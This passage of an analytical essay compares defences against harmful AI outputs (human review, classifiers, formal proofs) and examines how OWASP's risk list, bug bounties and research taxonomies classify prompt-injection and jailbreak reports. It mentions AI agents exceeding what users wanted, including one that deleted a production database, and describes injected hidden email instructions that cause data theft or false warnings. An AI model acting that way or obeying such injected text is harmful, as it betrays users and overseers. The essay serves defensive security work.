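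Paraphrasing an output before another language model reads it can help somewhat. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, it removed the borrowed style that gave most of the injections their authority. But the paraphrasing model has to read the original, so it may itself obey the instruction to leave out the warnings. The next model then receives a paraphrase with nothing suspicious in it.

### Human review

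People might catch what these mechanical steps miss. The largest test of this among coding agents comes from Anthropic, which was arguing for less manual review. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding assistant in a test environment. Claude Code can ask permission before it runs a command, and partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

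Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that judges each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the doubtful cases might catch more, because the testers also had to click through everything else.

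The number of approval prompts seems to be a large part of the problem. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep getting harmless requests stop reading them.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Evidence from ordinary use is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence, but a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously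 harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so their tasks may have differed.

When Claude Code presents a whole plan before it starts, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of these rejections must be a matter of taste, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted. Even so, the rate is some reason to ask people about a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

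Reviewing finished code has the same weakness as approving commands. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on accepting every change an assistant proposes: "I don’t read the diffs anymore." (A diff lists the changes to the code.) According to de Moura, people stop reviewing carefully once the code is good enough most of the time.

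Even an attentive reviewer can make a mistake if the approval prompt doesn't show what will run. The fix is to judge what will run and ignore the agent's description of it. Anthropic's classifier follows this rule. If the agent writes a file and then runs it, the classifier examines the file's contents. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier treats the whole chain as one action. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead to a bad decision. A prompt for a human can likewise show the full command in plain visible characters, and the program should ask again if anything changes after the approval.

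In 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier allowed 17% of the actions. In those errors, it had usually identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important infrastructure themselves.

Text meant for people is also hard to review because it can affect the reviewer. A reviewer can safely inspect a script tag in a plain text editor, but has to read a persuasive argument to assess it, and participants in the persuasion experiments were poor judges of accuracy. Anyone who screens weapon instructions learns what they contain. An organisation can at least choose its reviewers, give them time and sources, and let them see the text before a wider audience does. A well-chosen reviewer with enough time and sources can catch the bromide claim, though probably not as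 fast as a chatbot produces answers.

### Machine-checked proofs

If a computer can check every step of a proof, people don't have to read it, and it doesn't matter who wrote it or why. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects any nonsense a model hallucinates and the model has to try again.

*Lean*, a programming language and proof checker, treats every statement as a *type*, like the types "whole number" or "text" in ordinary programming. A proof of a statement is an object of that type. For example, this theorem says that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

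```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and h is a proof of P ∧ Q, which the theorem takes as given. The proof itself comes after `:=`. It pairs the second half of h, which proves Q, with the first half, which proves P. Lean computes the type of this pair, Q ∧ P, and compares it with what the theorem states. If the halves were in their original order, the type would be P ∧ Q and Lean would reject the proof.

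Other steps work similarly. If f is a proof that P implies Q, and p is a proof of P, then applying f to p gives a proof of Q.

Authors rarely write long proofs this way. They use *tactics*, commands that search for a proof and build the object automatically. Lean can tolerate complicated and even faulty tactics because its *kernel*, a comparatively small program, rechecks the entire finished object from basic rules like these. The same kernel checks proofs written by AI and by mathematicians.

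In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a 13-million-line Lean proof that Claude had written in 11 days. Reading it at one line per second would take 150 days without sleep. A person who wants to know whether the theorem holds can instead read its statement and the one-bit result from the kernel, the software that checks the proof. Unlike a chatbot answering yes or no about bromide, the proof's author doesn't determine that bit, and can't turn a "no" from the kernel into a "yes" without finding a flaw in the system.

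Proofs can also cover the software that receives AI outputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project checked the finished proofs with Rocq, which also has a kernel for this purpose.

The team started with existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it breaks. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains that the team compiled each test and its library into a single program and wrote a formal statement of what the test checks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each statement is that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. The statements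 assume one thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves.

A fuzz test can only try samples, while the proof covers every input smaller than 64 MB. An input of that size has about 512 million bits, so there are about 2^512,000,000 different ones. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes could trigger. If an application calls a library in exactly the way a proof describes, no text from a model can take over the library through a memory error.

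### What a proof leaves to trust

A proof establishes its theorem, which may be weaker than the reader thinks. Suppose someone proves that a sorting program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list is in order. The theorem should have stated that, for every input, the output is in order *and* contains the same items as the input. A careless or dishonest author can prove the weaker statement and claim that the sorting program is correct.

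The proofs for the 123 libraries have a limit of this kind, because a fuzz test calls a library in only one particular way. *Pre-QED* shows that a library can still have bugs even when the resulting proof holds. The researchers wrote broader test programs for 29 libraries, meant to model every legal way to use them, and published them as open challenges for others to prove.

Google DeepMind's proof about the messaging app Signal has a similar boundary. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write about 6.5 million lines of Lean to prove security properties of Signal's code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that describe the properties and the processor.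 Nothing proves that those lines are right, so people have to read them. They are only 0.4% of the total, which greatly reduces the reading, but any misunderstanding between author and reader will be in them. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a verification company, think the hard work has moved to this part (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026).

Bugs can also lie in whatever a proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that someone had proved correct in Lean. The proof did not cover Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run, and the fuzzing found a memory error there.

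The other danger is a bug in the checker itself. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker. Lean (2026) explained in its release notes that the kernel had skipped a check on certain nested data types, so a malicious proof could establish any statement. The bug also got past comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

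Nanoda didn't have that bug, but it had another. According to the developers' account, quoted in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, Kumar's proof took an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in the one place the kernel didn't check. Kumar had used an AI model and couldn't rule out that it had seen a public report of the nanoda bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Independent checking made cheating harder, because the false proof needed two separate bugs. But multiplying the two checkers' error rates would have greatly underestimated the risk of a false proof passing both, since this proof targeted both at once.

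It was Lean's second such repair in a week. The previous release had fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though that bug didn't affect comparator. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, many other systems have had kernel bugs too, including Isabelle.

A false proof can also bypass the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines that Lean marked as correct. They exploited a mismatch between the definition of a function that extracts pieces of text and its compiled version. For one extreme input, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole original. An optional feature lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code, so the lines could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from such a contradiction.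 The kernel worked correctly, and listing the proof's axioms, the assumptions it rests on, would have revealed an extra one for the compiler. A cautious reader therefore checks both the theorem's wording and its list of axioms before believing the result.

More proof checkers help, especially if different people write them. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) called for external checkers to return to Lean and wrote one. Carneiro has since proved parts of it correct, and that work exposed another bug. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows the results of about a dozen checkers on the same known-bad proof.

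Comparing checkers can uncover faults before anyone exploits them. *Keel* (2026) presents a proved-correct checker for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Its developers altered proofs at random, about 64 million times, and gave each result to Keel and to an existing checker called BCF. Whenever BCF accepted a step that Keel rejected, they examined it by hand. This fuzzing revealed five numbered bugs in BCF, two of which they found only this way. Keel never crashed during it.

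All this is of limited use to the chatbot's user. Lean has no definition of "safe to eat", and a theorem about bromide would depend on medical assumptions that someone has to write down and others have to accept. A correct proof can also be dangerous to publish, such as one showing that an attack on a widely used cipher works.

### Every defence against every receiver

The ratings below are judgments about typical use. "Works" means a defence reliably stops the harm named in the cell when set up properly, "partly" means it stops some of that harm, and "does not" means it makes little or no difference.

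| Defence | Software | Language model | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output encoding and parameterised queries | Works: the parser treats the text as data | Does not: the model still reads the words | Does not: the claim looks the same |
| Deleting control and invisible characters | Works: a terminal has nothing to act on | Partly: visible instructions remain | Partly: stops disguised displays, not plain lies |
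| Limits on which addresses a page or agent may contact | Partly: an approved site may pass the data on | Partly: blocks some leaks, not the injection | Partly: blocks bad links, not phone numbers |
| Grammar checks, schemas and constrained decoding | Works: malformed text never gets through, though a wrong command can | Partly: free-text fields can hold instructions | Does not: a valid field can hold a falsehood |
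| Sandboxes and least privilege | Works: damage stays within the limits | Partly: limits its actions, not its answers | Does not: the belief remains |
| Backups and undo | Works: lost data comes back | Partly: an operator can clear its context and memory | Does not: nobody can unread a text |
| Output classifiers and injection detectors | Partly: may miss code that exact checks catch | Partly: adaptive attacks get through | Partly: catch weapon instructions better than false facts |
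| Training models to resist injection, and marking outside text | Partly: fewer hijacked models send bad commands | Partly: adaptive attacks get through | Partly: fewer injected falsehoods arrive |
| Separate planners and data labels, as in CaMeL and FIDES | Works: injected text can't trigger forbidden actions if the policies are right | Partly: the model that reads the text is still exposed | Does not: a summary can still be false |
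| Checking claims against independent sources | Partly: extra sensors expose some false readings | Partly: catches false data, not instructions | Partly: misses omissions |
| Warnings and source labels | Does not: a parser ignores them | Partly: style can outweigh a label | Partly: some readers discount the text |
| Slower, shorter messages | Does not: a short command can do great damage | Does not: one sentence can be enough | Partly: less room for persuasion |
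| Fixed answer lists | Works: the operator can test every string | Works: no room for an instruction | Partly: safe only if every wrong choice is |
| Lists of reviewed packages | Works: the installer refuses anything else | Partly: limits what an agent installs, not what it suggests | Partly: stops the installation, not the mistaken belief |
| Training only on text from a different base model | Does not: the text is unchanged | Partly: hidden traits mostly fail to pass | Does not: the text is unchanged |
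| Limited audiences and delayed release | Partly: leaves time to fix a flaw | Does not: any model that reads the text can obey it | Partly: fewer people can misuse it |
| Normalising, stripping and rebuilding | Works: active parts don't survive | Partly: visible instructions survive | Partly: stops flashing images, keeps falsehoods |
| Paraphrasing by a second model | Partly: breaks code unless the model copies it | Partly: weakens an injection but exposes the paraphraser | Does not: a faithful paraphrase repeats the claim |
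| Human review | Partly: testers missed 86% of dangerous commands | Partly: reviewers can't see hidden text | Partly: the reviewer can be fooled too |
| Machine-checked proofs | Works: covers every input the theorem describes | Partly: can limit what injected text affects, not what the model writes | Partly: settles only claims that someone can formalise |

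## How risk lists and bug bounties draw the line

Before a company applies any of these defences, someone has to decide what kind of problem an output poses and who should fix it. Risk lists influence that decision by setting out what developers should guard against. The rules of *bug bounties*, programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their products, also influence it by determining which reports a company will treat as flaws.

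OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications lists the main risks in software built on language models. It has no legal force, but auditors and large customers treat OWASP's publications as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents.

### One attack in two entries

The 2025 edition came close to having one entry for each kind of threat. Improper Output Handling, in fifth place, covers applications that pass a model's output to other software without checking it. OWASP distinguishes this from "overreliance", or too much trust in the accuracy of a model's output. The 2025 edition renamed the 2023 list's Overreliance entry Misinformation and put it ninth, which shifted the focus from the user's behaviour to the output itself.

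This division fails when the output is code. The Misinformation entry includes "unsafe code generation", and in the first attack OWASP describes there, criminals register package names that chatbots tend to invent. The last scenario under Improper Output Handling mentions the same invented packages, along with generated code that is open to SQL injection. Both placements are defensible, since a developer has to believe the recommendation and a program has to install the package. But the Misinformation entry recommends training users and checking answers against trusted sources, while Improper Output Handling recommends encoding output and using parameterised queries, so a team that reads only one entry will miss the other's remedies. An installer that accepts only reviewed packages would stop the attack more reliably than any of these, but neither entry lists it as a remedy.

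In another scenario under Improper Output Handling, a user asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table in a database, and the application runs whatever the model writes. The query is valid, like the one that deleted every customer called O'Brien, so the problem has nothing to do with characters or parsing. The scenario would fit at least as well under Excessive Agency, the entry for applications that give a model more power than its job requires.

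### Votes and incidents

OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. Earlier editions ranked the risks entirely by a vote among practitioners. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to read them and found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

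The vote still counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overrule hundreds of practitioners. If a risk's vote v and incident record r are both scores from 0 to 1, its overall score is

¾v + ¼r

Suppose voters give one risk 0.3 and another 0.5. If their incident scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the first finishes slightly ahead, with 0.45 against 0.425. If the first risk's incident score were only 0.5, it would stay behind. Incident scores can therefore change the order, but only when the risk with the lower vote has a much higher incident score.

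The last column of this table is an interpretation of what puts a risk in each entry, and is not OWASP's own wording.

| Entry | 2025 | 2026 | What puts a risk here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | How the model was manipulated |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | The damage |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | What the application lets the model do |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | Where a component came from |
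| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | How the model or its data was corrupted |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | The damage, in money or lost service |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | What is wrong with the output |
| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 | What leaked |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Which component failed |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | What the application failed to check |

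Some entries name a cause, while others name a consequence or a missing safeguard, so one incident can belong in several. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, began with prompt injection and disclosed sensitive information. It also depended on a browser fetching an image from an address in the model's answer, which the 2026 edition places under Improper Output Handling. This overlap is acceptable in a list of risks but is a bigger problem for anyone counting incidents, because the totals depend on which entry they choose for each one.

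The most surprising result is that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten by incident count alone. The project leaders attribute this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams defend against prompt injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the same explanation could excuse a lack of recorded incidents for any risk that experts fear. Some of the shortfall could also come from how incidents are recorded. If a database describes an incident only as a data leak, nobody can tell that an injected sentence caused it.

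Improper Output Handling fell further than any other entry, even though its scope grew to include terminals that act on escape sequences and programs that automatically fetch addresses in a model's output. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell "because everything above it got more urgent". A lower rank doesn't show that a risk has shrunk, since people may just rate other risks as larger now. The ranking is also a poor guide to what a developer should fix first. Output encoding is exact and takes little work, so it makes sense to deal with the tenth risk on the list well before anyone has solved the first.

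### When a wrong answer becomes a wrong action

Misinformation moved in the opposite direction. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. The 2025 entry was mostly about people trusting fluent answers. The new one covers false or misleading output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an AI agent's action, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports.

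*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, quotes the document's reason for the change, which is that when a model's output drives a decision or a tool, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reviews a company's code and reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist. An engineer then spends three hours looking for it. If the assistant could also change the production system, it might try to fix something that wasn't broken.

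The argument is sound, and the agent that emptied a production database after misidentifying it as the test copy illustrates it well. But the incident count is weaker evidence than it looks. A vulnerability database records flaws in software, while a database of AI harms records harms to people, such as a lawyer citing invented court cases. Many of the misinformation incidents may be harms like the lawyer's. If so, the count would confirm that false answers often do harm, but not that they often do it through an agent's actions.

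According to Respan, the 2026 definition of Improper Output Handling covers unsafe use of a model's output, and that of Misinformation covers output that is wrong. This is close to the six-cell table's distinction between output that acts by its form and output that acts by its meaning, and it is no longer limited to cases where people are misled. Neither category covers harmful output that is true. For example, accurate instructions for making a nerve agent are not misinformation, and an application can display them correctly encoded.

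The 2025 edition put unsafe code under Misinformation. Respan reports that insecure code from AI assistants now belongs under Improper Output Handling, as the same failure at a different point in the pipeline. But when an assistant writes a program with a security hole, the output itself is bad, and careful handling on the way to the file would not have fixed it. By the new edition's own definitions, such code is at least as much a case of Misinformation.

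OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for agents, first published in December 2025. The LLM list covers a model as a component of an application, while the agent list covers models that can use tools, keep memories and take actions. When a wrong answer leads to a wrong action, the answer falls under the LLM list and the action under the agent list. OWASP advises people to read both.

The project leaders' main advice, quoted by Invicti, is to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. This is good advice for software. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth pointed out to ReversingLabs that what a fooled model may do is a question of permissions, which developers can set exactly. The advice helps much less when the fooled model's only output is a summary.

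### What the companies accept

Google started paying for reports about generative AI in October 2023. Under its original rules, whether a report qualified depended mostly on who was affected. The rules excluded misleading or forbidden content that people produce in their own session, including jailbreaks and hallucinations. They accepted prompt injections that invisibly change a victim's account, and injections into tools whose answers are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude getting a harmful answer that is already available online.

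In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explained why the program excluded jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who performs it, so it is hard to say how it harms users. Google rewards only the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, which could make it impossible to fix them all. Brown and Jaycox acknowledged that jailbreaks have real negative effects and said Google would give some researchers grants to study them.

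They also described how hard it is to confirm a report about a system that answers differently each time. Staff who can't reproduce a problem don't know whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the problem happens about once in a hundred tries. If it does, they would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. By then Google had received over 140 reports about its generative AI products. About one in six led to a fix, similar to the rate for its other bounties.

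In October 2025 Google moved these reports into a dedicated AI programme, announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). The programme combines the rewards for security flaws and for abuse, which Google had handled separately. Google directs reports of content problems to the feedback buttons inside each product. The buttons record details such as the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose a model's behaviour and change its training.

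SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying "We don’t believe a Vulnerability Reward Program is the right format" for content issues. The top reward of $20,000 is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in one of Google's main products, and leaking sensitive data can earn $15,000. SecurityWeek also reports that prompt injections are out of scope. This seems to apply only to injections that change nothing but content, because the programme accepts attacks that steal a victim's data, and prompt injection is an obvious way to do that.

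Microsoft's severity scale for flaws in AI systems rates a prompt injection by its effect on security. An attack that steals another user's data or takes privileged actions on their behalf is "Critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and "Important" if the victim has to click. On this scale, EchoLeak would be Critical, while SearchLeak, which needed a click on a link, would be Important.

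Microsoft assesses content issues separately, as either in or out of scope, and gives them no severity rating. Its categories include hate speech, self-harm, election interference, and information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that isn't readily available to the public. It considers how detailed the answer is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the system. "Information Integrity" covers false or misleading content created to deceive or to manipulate public understanding. The chatbot's bromide claim would probably not qualify, since nobody intended it to deceive or manipulate.

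In March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security programme, for problems that could do real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) lists third-party prompt injection first, including attacks that hijack a victim's agent to leak private information. Google and Microsoft treat the same attack mainly as a security flaw. The teams behind OpenAI's two programmes sort incoming reports and can pass them to each other.

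An injection has to work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold makes reports easy to check, since an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. It is less convincing as a measure of danger, because an attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet a criminal who sent it to 1,000 people could expect about 100 successes.

Jailbreaks are out of scope here too, although OpenAI runs occasional private programmes for particular harms, such as biological weapons. It may also accept other flaws if the reporter shows a direct path to user harm and specific steps to fix it. The safety programme paid up to $7,500 at launch, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. By comparison, exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's bug bounty can now earn up to $172,000, according to a November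 article by Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

### Four reports under three sets of rules

Suppose a researcher sends each company four reports about its assistant. In the first, the assistant's answer contains a script that the web page runs in another user's browser, a flaw known as *cross-site scripting*. In the second, a hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant send the reader's private data to a stranger without the reader clicking anything. In the third, a hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant end its summary with a false warning about a stolen password. In the fourth, a user gets the assistant to explain how to make a weapon.

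The table applies the published rules to these invented reports. Some rules leave room for judgment, so the companies' staff might decide differently.

| Report | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script injection | Accepts it as an ordinary security flaw | Would rate it as an ordinary software flaw, since the AI scale doesn't list it | Belongs with the security programme |
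| Injected data theft | Accepts it, with a reward of up to $15,000 | Rates it Critical | Accepts it under safety if it works at least half the time |
| False summary | Probably sends it to product feedback | Could treat it as manipulated output, as a content issue, or both | Doesn't name it, but could accept it case by case |
| Jailbreak | Sends it to product feedback | Assesses it as content, without a severity rating | Excludes it from the public programme |

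The first row is straightforward. Google has long listed cross-site scripting among the common flaws it pays for, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the script. The companies also treat the last row fairly consistently. They disagree about which team should handle data theft, but all three want it reported.

None of these risk lists and bug bounties clearly covers the false summary, although it and the data theft both begin when the assistant reads a stranger's email and obeys it. Only the wording of the hidden request differs, and removing invisible text from emails would stop both. Rules that pay by consequence give a researcher who discovers the hidden text a good reason to keep working until it steals something, because one who stops at the false summary may receive nothing for finding the same weakness.

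Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks hardly apply to this report. The false warning appears in someone else's session, so there is a clear victim. Two reports of text hidden in the same way are duplicates, even if the text differs. An attacker can word the request in endless ways, but a program can still delete the invisible characters that hide it. This suggests treating it as a bug. Google's reasons do apply when the model produces a false summary only because it misread an email, and Google has a fair point that accepting every such mistake would overwhelm its staff with reports.

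Google declined to act on FireTail's report of invisible characters because they could only lead to social engineering, but its AI bounty accepts some attacks that enable phishing, which is also social engineering. These attacks plant persistent HTML on a Google-branded page for other users, and they qualify if they are convincing and the page doesn't warn that a user supplied the content. Google seems to distinguish the two cases because planted HTML looks like a traditional web flaw, while a planted sentence looks like content.

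A false password warning fits two descriptions in Microsoft's rules. Its severity scale lists an attacker's ability to "influence or manipulate the generated output" as one possible effect of prompt injection, but the same page sends content-related issues to a separate process with no severity ratings. The warning might also fall under Information Integrity, although tricking one person into making a phone call isn't an obvious case of manipulating public understanding.

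### The same problem in research taxonomies

Researchers who classify attacks face the same choices, but without a rewards budget to consider. AI 100-2, the 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST, groups attacks on generative AI largely by the attacker's aim, such as disrupting a service, making its output untrustworthy, extracting private information, or getting around restrictions on its use. This separates the false summary from the jailbreak, whereas Google's rules would probably send both to the same feedback button. But an injected falsehood and an injected command can both be ways of making output untrustworthy, even though the first requires fact-checking and the second requires tighter permissions.

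MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, lists prompt injection and jailbreaks as techniques, and harm to users and to society separately, among the possible impacts. This keeps causes separate from consequences, but leaves readers to work out which technique leads to which harm.

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses explicitly records how one weakness leads to another. One of its examples is a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked what users typed but not what the model wrote, which allowed cross-site scripting. MITRE lists the missing check and the cross-site scripting as separate weaknesses and links them as a chain. EchoLeak could be described in the same way, by linking the injection, the faulty link filter and the leak instead of choosing a single heading.

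*Talk is (Not) Cheap*, which separates harmful text from harmful actions, is the largest attempt to sort attacks on language models. It draws on 932 papers from 2023 to 2026, from which a language model extracted 2,521 distinct groups of attacks. It separates the two categories because they need different defences, with content filters for harmful text and access controls and sandboxes for harmful actions. This is a good reason for the distinction, since classifying an attack then helps a developer choose a defence.

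The taxonomy has two systems that don't always agree. One is a tree that follows how researchers publish attacks, and the other is a grid that crosses four kinds of target with six kinds of technique. In the tree, jailbreaking includes 36 types of "unauthorized execution & agency abuse", such as misuse of an agent's permission to use tools, so a hijacked agent falls in the same category as a chatbot that swears. The grid's rule about output and execution would put the same attacks under hijacking.

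The grid also has a gap. Its cell for stealing information through injected outside text contains no attack types, which *Talk is (Not) Cheap* attributes to a limit of the papers it collected. Yet its own audit of benchmarks finds that two, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test that cell, and EchoLeak is a real example of such an attack. A likely explanation is that the classification allows only one target per attack, and a leak through an agent is also a hijacking because the agent has to do something to send the data out.

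A more serious gap concerns attacks that resemble the false summary. None of the six benchmarks in the audit tests whether outside text can get past a model's safety training and make it produce harmful content, as opposed to harmful actions. Chang and colleagues found a similar shortage when they compared benchmarks against their nine-dimension taxonomy. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* suggests that this gap exists because such an attack has to defeat two defences at once, against outside instructions and against harmful content. A false password warning may need to defeat only the first, since it looks like an ordinary security notice and gives a safety-trained model little reason to refuse.

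In its reliability checks, a second language model reclassified 200 attacks. It agreed with the first model on the target 94.5% of the time, but on the exact cell, which also requires agreeing on the technique, only 80.5% of the time. People who sorted a smaller sample agreed on the exact cell 86.1% of the time. So it seems easier to agree on what an attack achieves than on how it works. That helps explain why bounty rules focus on consequences, even though the fix often depends on the technique.

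Researchers and bounty programs also focus on different attacks. About 74% of the attack types in the grid are meant to get harmful content out of a model. The public bounties mostly exclude these and pay for reports of attacks that steal data or hijack accounts. Counts of attack types don't measure danger, and researchers can study jailbreaks with only access to a chatbot. But a company that relies on its bounty to learn about new attacks will hear little about the kind that researchers publish most.

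### Should safety and security stay separate?

The case for keeping the line is mostly practical. Cross-site scripting and jailbreaks need different people to fix them. A web developer can encode an angle bracket in an afternoon, while a safety team may need to retrain a model or adjust a classifier, then measure whether it refuses more harmless requests, such as help with chemistry homework. A good scripting fix also stops the script from ever running again, and the developer can keep the original attack as a permanent test. Improving a classifier only makes jailbreaks succeed less often, so someone has to decide whether the remaining success rate is acceptable.

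Combining the two jobs could make both worse. A security team that treated every jailbreak as a bug might block the exact wording in the report and close it, even though other wordings would still work. A safety team that treated invisible characters as a model behaviour problem might train the model to ignore them most of the time, when a few lines of code would remove them altogether. Google's argument for its feedback buttons also partly applies here, because an emailed screenshot of a bad answer may not show which model wrote it.

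In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), Qi and colleagues argue that managing AI risk needs both points of view, but that the two fields developed separately and use the words "safety" and "security" inconsistently. Roughly, safety is about preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security is about protecting the system from people who want to exploit it. A prompt injection that puts a false warning in a summary is a failure of both, since an attacker exploits the assistant and the assistant then misleads its user.

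A strict division lets each team give an answer that is right about its own job but doesn't stop the user from calling the number. The security team can say that no data leaked and no account changed, while the safety team can say that the model wrote a polite, ordinary-looking paragraph that broke no content rule.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages of handling a report. The practical case supports separate teams for repairs, but not making outsiders guess which team they need or rejecting a report because it fits neither description. OpenAI's arrangement for passing reports between its programmes and Google's decision to have one panel review rewards for both abuse and security are both improvements. Neither guarantees that a report of a false summary will be considered, since the programmes still have to recognise it as something they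 cover.

Under a better intake rule, reviewers would check whether someone other than the reporter controlled the text, whether it reliably changed what a victim saw or what their system did, and where in the chain a specific repair could stop it. The false password warning passes all three checks, and the repair goes to whoever can strip the hidden text. A jailbreak in the user's own session fails the first check and can go to the safety team, along with the details that team needs. The bromide claim has no attacker, so it belongs in product feedback, but someone there has to be responsible for false answers that could put a reader in hospital. Reviewers would still have to judge how reliably an attack must work to qualify. The threshold could depend on how many people an attacker can reach, since requiring success in half of all attempts is far too strict for something that anyone can send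 to a million inboxes.
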